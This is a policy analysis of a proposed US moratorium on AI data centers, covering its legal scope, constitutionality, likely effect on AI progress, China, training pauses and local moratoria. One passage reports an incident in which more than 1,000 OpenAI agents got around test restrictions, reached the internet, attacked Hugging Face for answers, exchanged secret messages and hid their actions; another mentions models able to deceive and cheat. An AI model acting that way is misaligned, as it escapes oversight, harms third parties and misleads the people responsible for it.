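| 30 MW air-cooled cloud hall with 8 kW racks | Met only if customers run AI there "at scale" | Not met, unless the hall can deliver 20 kW to a rack | Probably not covered |
| 100 MW liquid-cooled campus | Makes no difference | Met | Covered, even if it does no AI work |
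| New chips in an existing AI data center | Already covered | Already covered | Barred, if a chip swap is "upgrading" |

The training site would have room for about 100 of the racks Microsoft uses at Fairwater, or around 7,000 chips. A court would probably call that "at scale", but a university with 200 chips would be a much harder case.

The moratorium might not cover the cloud hall at first but could apply to it later. If the owner fitted liquid cooling to one row of racks so that a customer could run AI, the hall would meet the physical test, and a court could treat the conversion as construction of a new AI data center. The owner could avoid that risk only by leaving the hall unchanged.

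### What counts as upgrading

The bill doesn't define upgrading, and its sponsors have described it differently. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes halting "the expansion of existing data centers", which suggests larger buildings or more power. *Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary, describes a halt on "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", which could leave out existing sites. But the bill itself covers "new or existing" data centers, and courts follow the text of a law over a press release.

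The text probably bars a company from replacing its chips with better ones. It defines an AI data center to include equipment and server racks as well as buildings, and most people would call putting a faster chip in a computer an upgrade. Replacing a broken chip with the same model would be a repair. After a few years, though, the manufacturer may no longer make that model, and the operator would have to either install a better chip, which would arguably be illegal, or leave the slot empty.

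How strict the halt would be depends heavily on whether companies could install new chips in existing data centers. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a company that could install them would double its computing power without a new building or more electricity. If it couldn't, its computing power would slowly shrink as chips failed.

If upgrading is read broadly, the bill would also block improvements that Sanders presumably wants, such as replacing diesel generators with batteries or evaporative towers with chillers that use less water. The bill has no exception for work that reduces pollution or water use.

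### Work already under way

Under the bill, construction could not "commence or proceed", so the moratorium would also apply to data centers already being built, a question Sanders had left open in December. Work would stop on the unfinished parts of Abilene, the Louisiana campus and Saline, while any completed halls could keep running.

The bill would apply to projects that already have permits, which many building restrictions spare. It has no exception for national security or for making a half-finished building safe. Read literally, it would require a contractor to leave a roof half finished. Maine's governor vetoed a state moratorium because of a project already under way, and a national moratorium would raise the same problem at hundreds of sites. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke advise developers to specify in their contracts who would pay for idle workers, stored equipment and longer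 insurance.

The bill sets no fine or other penalty for building during the moratorium. It would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But state and local governments issue most data center permits, so that last power may have little effect. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop illegal construction, and a company that defied the court's order would face penalties for contempt. Neighbors probably couldn't bring such a case themselves, because courts rarely let private people enforce a federal law that doesn't give them the right to sue. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on whether the president wanted it.

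### The conditions for ending the halt

The bill divides the three conditions that Sanders described to the Senate into eight requirements.

| What new laws must ensure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The government reviews and approves AI products before release as safe and effective | "AI products" could include anything from a frontier model to a phone keyboard |
| Policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers | Could mean an attempt to prevent job losses or actual success |
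| AI companies' wealth is shared with the American people | No amount or method |
| New data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills | Someone must estimate what bills would otherwise have been |
| They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | No allowance for small effects |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | No definition of an affected community |
| They receive no government subsidy | No definition of a subsidy |
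| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | Clearer, because the bill names prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements |

The bill joins its three conditions with "and", so the new laws would have to cover safety, workers and communities together. That reading fits the way Sanders described the bill to the Senate. Science and Power's *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, which defends the bill, argues that Congress would need to meet only one of the conditions. The bill does ask for "1 or more laws", but that phrase lets Congress choose between one big law and several smaller ones.

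Some of the bill's requirements are impossible to meet if taken literally. No government has ever prevented a major new technology from displacing any workers. Even a data center that runs entirely on solar power needs concrete and steel, and making them releases carbon dioxide. In a shared electricity market, nearly any large new customer raises someone's power bill a little, at least for a time.

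The bill's jobs requirement calls for "putting policies in place to prevent job displacement". A law that taxed automation or paid companies to retrain their staff could meet this requirement even if some people still lost their jobs. The bill sets no maximum number of job losses and names nobody to count them. On this reading, Congress could meet the requirement fairly easily, but it wouldn't give workers much protection.

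The approval requirement is modeled on drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration approves a new drug only after its maker shows that it is safe and effective for a particular use. A chatbot has thousands of uses, so a regulator would first have to decide what the chatbot should be effective at. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to meeting this requirement, but it would not cover ordinary AI products.

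On wealth, Sanders has since offered his own method, proposing in June that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a legal blog, argues that this would be an unconstitutional seizure of property. Congress wouldn't have to go nearly that far to end the moratorium, since an ordinary tax on AI companies, with the money going to the public, would seem to be enough.

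The local veto could be the hardest requirement to put into practice. Saline Township would surely count as an affected community, and its board could have refused the OpenAI campus without facing a ruinous lawsuit. But a data center in Virginia can raise electric bills in New Jersey. If everyone whose bill might rise counts as affected, a data center in PJM's region would have an affected community of 67 million people.

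### Congress could ignore its own conditions

One Congress can't stop the next from changing its laws, so a later Congress could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law that does nothing about jobs, safety or electric bills. But if Congress met all eight of the bill's requirements without expressly ending the moratorium, construction would still be illegal, because the bill requires a new law to include "a provision" that "expressly terminates" it.

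In practice, the moratorium would be an indefinite ban that only new legislation could lift. Under the Senate's usual rules, 41 senators can block most bills, and the president can veto a bill that passes. If Congress is as slow to act on AI as Sanders says, the moratorium could last for years after most members wanted it to end.

Sanders's supporters can reasonably see an advantage in this. AI companies can currently spend money to stop Congress from acting and keep building in the meantime. Under a moratorium, each month of delay would cost them billions of dollars, so they would have a strong reason to help pass worker protections and safety laws. But their cheapest option would be to lobby for the one-sentence repeal.

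Purser shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but calls the list of conditions "a progressive policy grab bag" and thinks tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. Omaar (2026) argues in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, a statement from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez started with the moratorium and then looked for reasons to support it. But Sanders had been talking about jobs and the power of billionaires long before he called for a halt, which suggests he didn't adopt those two reasons to justify it. Purser's criticism is harder to answer. Under the bill as written, a senator who supports safety tests for AI but opposes rules on union labor would have to accept both or keep construction stopped.

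### Reports from the Energy Department

The Energy Secretary would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center in the country. The report would cover the site's water use, energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, air quality at the fence line, wastewater, waste heat, cooling chemicals, noise, pay and benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs. It would also have to identify the financial vehicles behind each site, such as the venture that owns Meta's Louisiana campus.

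These reports would fill some large gaps, since there is no federal register of data centers and the companies wouldn't tell Senator Warren what they pay for power. The bill would require the Energy Department to report the companies' agreements with utilities. It doesn't specify how the department should treat trade secrets, and companies would probably fight over that.

Operators must certify in each report that the data center has not used any federal, state or local subsidies. Troutman Pepper Locke counts 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers, so many operators of existing sites could not truthfully certify this. The bill doesn't explain what would happen to them.

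Science and Power points out that Congress could require the reports without halting construction. The reports would be useful to both sides, since much of the argument about electricity bills, water and jobs depends on figures that only the companies have.

### The ban on hardware exports

The fourth and last section of the bill would require the Commerce Secretary, from the day the bill became law, to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws "comparable" to those that Congress must pass to end the moratorium. The ban would cover hardware for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere.

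The sponsors' summary describes this hardware as "advanced AI chips and computing hardware" from the United States. The bill's definition covers all semiconductors and every product that contains an integrated circuit, which includes network switches, storage drives, and nearly every other electronic device. The bill narrows this scope according to how the buyer would use the product, so a company could still export laptops for office work but perhaps not a digital thermostat for an AI data center.

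The ban would also cover re-exports, where goods go from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. For example, a French company that had bought American servers for its accounts department could not sell them to another French company for AI work unless France had comparable laws.

The bill doesn't define "comparable" or state how many of the eight requirements a country must match. The European Union's AI Act provides for checks on some high-risk systems before sale, but developers do most of those checks themselves, and the act doesn't cover electric bills or union construction jobs. If a country had to match most of the list, none would qualify, including the United States, because Congress hasn't passed the laws used for the comparison.

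Existing American export controls usually let a company apply for a license to make a particular sale, but the bill's export ban has no licenses and no exceptions for allies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, says the ban would "stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. Purser objects that the ban would use America's influence over chip supplies to pursue labor and environmental demands instead of agreements on AI safety.

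The export ban would also outlast the moratorium. If a law ended "the moratorium under this subsection", construction could resume in the United States, but companies in Japan or Britain still couldn't buy American hardware for their AI data centers until Congress repealed the export ban separately. Sanders may have intended this to press other countries to regulate AI, or it could be a drafting mistake. The bill has at least one slip elsewhere, since it defines an AI data center only for the section on the moratorium and then uses the term again in the section on exports.

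### How AI Now would write it

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, presents Sanders's bill as a strong example in its advice to Congress, *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, but its recommendations differ from the bill in important ways.

AI Now wants a "time-bound" halt on approving and building new data centers. It doesn't say how long the national halt should last, though it cites a call by Indigenous groups for a three-year halt on tribal lands. A halt with a fixed end date would expire unless Congress extended it, whereas the one in Sanders's bill would continue until Congress acted to end it. A fixed date would also give developers an idea of when they could resume work.

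AI Now wants a halt to give states, towns and utility regulators time to write their own rules, while Sanders wants Congress to write national ones. AI Now still thinks a national halt is needed, because developers can move to places with weaker rules. It cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, close enough to affect the same people's air and water.

AI Now also recommends a clause to protect stricter state and local rules from federal preemption, and offers sample wording. Sanders's bill has no such clause. The omission probably wouldn't matter much during the halt, since a state that banned more data centers than Congress did would not be contradicting federal law. It could matter a lot afterward, because a later Congress might meet Sanders's conditions with weak national standards and then use them to override stronger state laws, as many Republicans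 have wanted to do since 2025.

Sanders's requirement for local approval would need extra wording to apply on federal land, where the government doesn't generally need state permits. Congress can give up that immunity if it does so clearly, as it did in the Clean Air Act, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. Without similar wording in Sanders's bill, a town couldn't veto a data center at a nearby military base.

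### Does Congress have the power?

States and towns normally decide what people may build. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a national moratorium "an extraordinary reach by the federal government into hyper-local decisions". That is mainly a policy objection, but Congress also needs a specific power in the Constitution for every law it passes.

For the moratorium, Congress would rely on its power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts let Congress regulate the channels of that commerce, such as highways, its instrumentalities, such as trucks, and local economic activity that substantially affects it. In 1942 the Supreme Court upheld a federal limit on wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price.

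Data centers fit these categories well. Federal courts treat the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce, as the Congressional Research Service's *Crime, the Commerce Clause, and the Internet* (2025) explains. According to a summary by Legis1, the agency's September 2026 report on data centers concluded that Congress could probably regulate their siting and construction directly, although no court has ruled on the question.

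The effect on electricity prices may be an even better argument, because a data center in one PJM state can raise prices in a dozen others. The bill's findings mention neither this effect nor interstate commerce. Courts don't require such findings, but findings can help defend a law, and Sanders could easily add some.

Congress also can't order state officials to carry out its policies. The moratorium seems safe from that objection because it would stop builders directly, without requiring states to refuse permits. Some of the later laws could be vulnerable. For example, courts would probably strike down a law ordering state legislatures to stop giving tax breaks to data centers. Congress could get much the same result by forbidding companies to accept the tax breaks, or by withholding some federal money from states that offered them.

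### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A rule that only restricts how owners use their property sometimes counts as a taking. Developers with half-built data centers would argue that the moratorium is a taking.

The leading case involved land around Lake Tahoe, where a regional agency stopped most development for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The owners argued that even a temporary ban on building automatically entitled them to payment. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). It said courts should judge each case separately, though it suggested that a halt of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

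Under that approach, courts consider how much money the owner loses, whether the owner had reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government took. The length of the halt also matters. Vorys, a law firm that advises developers, adds in *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* that a claim is stronger if a supposedly temporary halt keeps getting longer or works as a ban.

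Sanders's moratorium would be easier to challenge than the one at Lake Tahoe. It has no end date, and it would stop fully permitted projects on which companies had already spent billions. But the owners would keep their land and could use it for something else, such as a warehouse or a data center that the bill doesn't cover. Someone who had only bought a field would therefore have a weak claim, much weaker than that of an owner with a half-finished liquid-cooled hall, which is of little use for anything else.

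The closest federal precedent favors the government. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to the war effort. The mine owners later sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, partly because it had never occupied the mines. Like the proposed moratorium, the order stopped a lawful activity nationwide with no fixed end date. But courts give the government wide latitude in wartime, and they might not accept a warning about AI as an equivalent emergency.

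A more recent case gives developers some hope. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who couldn't pay. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that landlords could seek compensation and later refused to rehear the case, according to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*. Poist (2025) reported for a landlords' association, in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, that the government then gave up trying to overturn the ruling. However, those landlords had to let other people stay on their property, which courts treat as more serious than a limit on building, and a data center moratorium would not require developers to do that.

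Developers would probably lose if they argued that the moratorium was automatically a taking, but some owners of half-built sites could win individual cases. If investors had spent half of the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene and needed an 8% return, each year of delay would cost them about $1.3 billion, before counting lost business. Owners who won would get money from the Treasury but couldn't restart construction. Congress could avoid many of these claims by exempting projects already under way, but companies could then finish some of the largest data centers in the world.

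## Would stopping construction in the United States slow AI?

Halting data center construction in the United States would probably slow AI, but only by a few months for each year the halt lasted. Much of AI companies' progress comes from better methods, which don't require new buildings, and the companies could build some of the blocked data centers abroad. The export ban in Sanders's bill would prevent much of that relocation, but it would leave China as the only large country still adding AI hardware.

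Sanders has not set out his argument step by step. A construction halt would slow AI only if progress depends on more compute and companies need new American data centers to get it. The delay would help only if somebody used the extra time well.

### How much of the progress comes from hardware

Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute or by using better algorithms and data to get more out of the compute they have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two effects. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. It estimates the effect of extra compute from Meta's Llama models, which come in families that share a training recipe but differ in size, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods.

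By this estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, they would still have gained about 0.3 points a year, slightly more than half as much.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. One Llama family implies a fourfold gain a year and another implies twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. If the true figure is 1, better methods contributed nothing, and freezing hardware would stop progress.

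Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 100 trillion trillion operations each, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released the year before. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its rated speed could do this in about a month. Companies can therefore keep training models of this size for years in the data centers they already have.

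Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because the final training run takes only part of a company's compute. The many experiments beforehand and customers' use of the model afterward also require it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

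The world's AI computing capacity has also grown quickly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). That growth may be slowing, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Nearly all of these chips need a building with enough power and cooling, so Sanders is right that data centers are a bottleneck.

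### A rough calculation

Suppose that hardware grows threefold a year and efficiency sixfold. After a year, developers could train a model as good as one that would have needed 18 times their original compute with the old methods. If a worldwide freeze stopped hardware from growing, the gain would be only sixfold.

Because these gains compound, a drop from 18-fold to sixfold a year would slow progress by less than two-thirds. At sixfold a year, an 18-fold gain would take log 18 ÷ log 6, or about 1.6 years, which is 19 months instead of 12. A 12-month freeze would therefore allow about 7.4 months of normal progress, setting AI back by about four and a half months.

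The capability scores of Ho and colleagues lead to a similar estimate. Gaining 0.3 points in a year instead of 0.55 is equivalent to about six and a half months of progress at the normal rate. The loss is slightly larger because the compute used to train the leading models has grown faster than the world's total supply.

### Why the calculation may mislead

The calculation assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of hardware. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and under a freeze those experiments would compete with paying customers for the same chips. If efficiency then improved only threefold a year, a 12-month freeze would allow 4.6 months of normal progress, a delay of more than seven months.

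Some methods also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one 4 times as efficient. Without bigger training runs, developers would get less out of such discoveries. He thinks the effect is modest, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enormously in that time.

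AI has started to speed up the search for better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by her employer, the evaluation group METR. She concludes that AI has probably already doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress compared with the period before AI did much of the research. If efficiency now improves 36-fold a year, fitting two years of sixfold gains into one, a year's freeze would set AI back by less than three months at that pace. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage would limit how many of them a company could run.

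Many safety researchers worry most about a runaway loop, in which AI improves the methods for building AI, and the better AI then improves them faster. Davidson describes models of this loop that hold hardware fixed, which is roughly what a successful moratorium would do. In these models, progress accelerates sharply within months if each round of improvements outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Otherwise, the acceleration dies out. Nobody knows which would happen. If progress did accelerate this way, a halt to construction would have come too late to prevent it.

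Companies could also replace the chips in existing buildings. Sanders's bill probably forbids this, but a weaker moratorium might not. If new chips did 40% more work for the same power each year and companies could replace all their old chips, total computing capacity would still grow 40% a year. The delay from a one-year halt would then shrink to about three months.

The bill would cut off new capacity quickly because it stops construction that has already begun. A halt that exempted projects already under way might have little effect for its first year or two, while companies finished them.

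A shortage of chips could affect the use of AI more than its development. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI's output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Under a freeze, a company could reserve chips for developing its next model by raising prices or limiting customers' use. That would slow the spread of AI through the economy, as Sanders wants, but would do less about the most dangerous models, which may not have been released yet.

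### Where the data centers would go instead

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge argues in Asterisk that companies would build in friendlier countries instead. Customers would hardly notice the distance. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their demands on energy and land, but the industry kept growing in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

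But Singapore is a small city-state with large neighbors, while the United States has most of the industry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. To absorb all of America's share, those countries would have to install chips five times as fast as they have been.

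The Gulf states have money, energy and land, and they want the business. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is about twice the size of the Abilene campus, while the United States was on course to add 15 to 25 gigawatts for AI in about two years. The Gulf could build more than projected if American companies needed it to, but power plants and transmission lines would still take years. Building in Europe would be harder. Electricity is expensive there, and Dublin and Amsterdam have restricted new data centers because their grids are strained.

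The table extends the rough calculation to these cases. It assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year throughout and that each country would otherwise get the same share of new hardware as it has since 2022.

| Case | Yearly growth in world hardware | Normal progress made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3-fold | 12 months |
| US halt, with half of the lost building moving abroad | 2.3-fold | 10.9 months |
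| US halt, with other countries building as before | 1.6-fold | 9.3 months |
| US halt and an export ban that works, with only China adding hardware | 1.2-fold | 8.2 months |
| Worldwide freeze | None | 7.4 months |

These figures are only as reliable as their assumptions, but they suggest that the delay depends heavily on how much construction moves abroad. If half the lost construction did, a one-year halt would delay AI by about one month. With an effective export ban, the delay would be nearly four months.

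The export ban, which would at first cover nearly every country, therefore matters much more to Sanders's purpose than the attention it has received suggests. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so to cover them the Commerce Department would have to apply the ban to foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, as it already does in some of its controls on China.

A strict ban would leave American chip companies with almost no legal buyers for their best AI products, at home or abroad. Purser warns that long-running export controls also push other countries to develop their own chips, as they have pushed China. The ban might work well for a year or two and then steadily become less effective.

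### Would China win the race?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected to Sanders's call because he said it would let China win the AI race. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, makes the same case. It argues that powerful countries tend to set the safety rules, so a country that gave up its lead would also lose its say in how others use AI, and there would then be "no pause button to press".

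The United States would begin a halt with far more compute than China. The shares reported by Bogaart and colleagues imply about seven times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten and says it is growing. If China started with one-seventh of American capacity and American capacity stood still, China would catch up in about three years by doubling its capacity every year, or in a little under two by tripling it. A one-year halt would leave the United States well ahead in hardware, but the bill's open-ended halt might not.

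China's pace depends heavily on whether it can get advanced chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in that argument. Sanders's export ban would stop any AI chip sales to China that existing rules allow. Many of the people who accuse him of helping China favor looser export rules than his bill would impose.

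The best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months, a much smaller gap than the one in hardware. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A long halt would erase a lead of several months. If an effective export ban set American companies back nearly four months a year and did not slow Chinese companies, China could catch up within a year or two, even with less hardware.

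This makes the China objection stronger than it appears from the hardware figures. But the objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that American companies could keep up their pace during a moratorium by using better methods and foreign data centers. China would gain a lot only if the moratorium slowed American AI considerably, which is what Sanders wants it to do.

The argument in Astral Codex Ten also applies better to safety testing than to a construction moratorium. A company can run tests and publish reports without losing much of its hardware advantage, but a moratorium would stop that advantage from growing.

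Sanders rejects the idea that winning the AI race is what matters. He wrote in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) that an AI that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem", not an American or Chinese one. Building the most advanced systems first doesn't help much if the danger is that nobody can control them, but it matters a great deal if the danger is what a hostile government would do with AI it can control. People who disagree about the moratorium often disagree about which of these dangers is more likely.

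An agreement with China would deal with both dangers better than an American halt. The findings in the U.S. Senate text of the moratorium bill quote two AI executives on slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. The bill would start an American halt without waiting for anyone else, so neither statement is an endorsement of it.

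### Pausing AI itself

The bill would pause the construction of new AI data centers, though Sanders's office described it in March as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". People worried about AI had been asking for a more direct pause on its development since 2023.

In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the best available, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The laboratories didn't pause, and Musk announced his own AI company,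 xAI, that July.

Sanders moved toward this approach on 10 August 2026, when he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg. He reminded them that their companies had promised to stop if their systems became too dangerous to control. "Pause AI development," he wrote, according to Ya Libnan's *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. He said the Senate would act if they didn't. Researchers had recently used AI to develop new viruses, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of models going out of control.

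The incident he then described at greatest length happened at OpenAI. More than 1,000 of its AI agents got around the restrictions on a test, reached the internet, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers. They exchanged secret messages and tried to hide what they had done. On 3 September, Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

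Sanders presented the bill on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the most advanced development until the department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, whereas the moratorium bill sets no penalty. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill.

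| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Building data centers and using existing models | After at least six months |
| Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Training new models on existing hardware | When Congress passes a law ending it |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Developing the most advanced AI | Building data centers and developing ordinary AI | When federal safety rules are in place; the superintelligence ban is permanent |

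If companies obeyed it, a direct pause on dangerous training would work much faster than a construction halt, because the training would stop on the first day. It wouldn't put electricians out of work. A pause is also practical for companies. In August, Altman said that OpenAI had temporarily paused some of its training, Axios reported.

A pause in training is harder to define and check than a halt to construction, however. The September bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Software already does that at many tasks, so a regulator would have to decide which abilities count and how to test for them. Construction is visible from the road, but a training run looks much like other data center work. A company that kept building during a one-year pause would also resume training with far more hardware, so its next model could be a much bigger jump.

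Amodei, who runs one of the companies Sanders wrote to, has also changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026, he thought that models could deceive and cheat well enough to be useful for this research, and that an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to slow improvement without halting training, and to have outside evaluators work inside each company.

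This gives Sanders a better answer than he had in December 2025 to the question of how the time would be used. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and possible presidential candidate, told Axios that "a pause is fine — but then what?" Safety researchers now have a long list of things to study, but neither a construction halt nor a pause makes companies study them. Congress would also have to fund the research or require it, and the moratorium bill does neither.

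### Are data centers the right target?

Purser calls the moratorium "an attempted double-bank shot at AI safety". The government would restrict construction to limit compute, and limit compute to slow AI, with some of the effect lost at each step.

The best reason to target data centers is that they are hard to hide. A gigawatt campus needs a power connection as large as a city's, and satellites can photograph it. For the same reason, many proposals for an international AI agreement rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A cap on compute would also limit how many copies of a dangerous AI could run at once, however clever its methods were.

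That reason gets weaker as AI becomes more efficient. California's law on the most advanced models applies to those trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that line. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer in 2028 could match a 2026 model with one thirty-sixth of the compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute, because small, unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more compute.

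OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on the models themselves. He would measure how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and have companies stop at agreed levels until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in OpenAI's own results GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

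*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes instead limiting how much compute a company spends on making its AI more capable. The company could use the rest for safety research or for serving customers. Regulators would need access to the company's records and would have to settle many arguments about what counts as safety work. A construction moratorium would avoid those arguments, but each company would decide how to use its scarce chips and might well cut safety research before delaying its next model.

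## What have state and local moratoria done?

Local governments across the United States adopted well over a hundred data center moratoria in 2026, and New York became the first state to impose one. Most were short, exempted projects already under way and gave officials time to write rules. They delayed some projects, but it is less clear how many they stopped for good. Several collapsed soon after a developer sued. It is too early for any to have had much effect on electric bills.

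### Denver

Mayor Mike Johnston announced Denver's moratorium on 23 February 2026, and Sanders said the same day that his own idea was no longer "fringe". Denver had no zoning or environmental rules written for data centers. Johnston expected to need "several months" to work out rules on land, energy and water use, zoning and electricity costs, according to Denver7's *City of Denver announces pause on new data centers*.

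The argument started over a 180,000-square-foot data center that CoreSite was building in Elyria-Swansea, a historically disadvantaged neighborhood. E&E News' *The data center debate comes to Denver* reports that it would use enough electricity for nearly 20,000 homes. That is about 20 megawatts, right at the size threshold in Sanders's bill.

Denver's moratorium did not stop CoreSite's data center, because the city spared projects it had already approved and those under construction (Naked Denver's *Denver Moves to Pause New Data Center Proposals*). Officials knew of no other data centers planned in Denver, though CoreSite still needed permits for later phases (The Denver Gazette, 2026). The city could therefore block at most the rest of CoreSite's campus right away. The pause it later passed lasts a year or until Denver adopts its data center rules, whichever comes first (Broadband Breakfast's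 *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*).

Denver's moratorium mattered more as an example. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) found in local meeting records that a commission in neighboring Englewood and residents of Clinton, Iowa, had both pointed to it. Sanders was right that halting data centers had become a mainstream idea, but Denver wanted time to write zoning and water rules, not to slow AI down.

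### Maine

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In April its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have stopped the state and its towns from issuing permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. A 13-member council would have studied where data centers should go and reported by February 2027.

Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April over one project, a $550 million data center that developers wanted to put in a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had closed in 2023, and earlier plans to redevelop it had failed. Mills wrote in her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026) that the project was under contract, had several of its permits and would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She expected it to avoid the harms that worried the bill's sponsors because it would reuse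 the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

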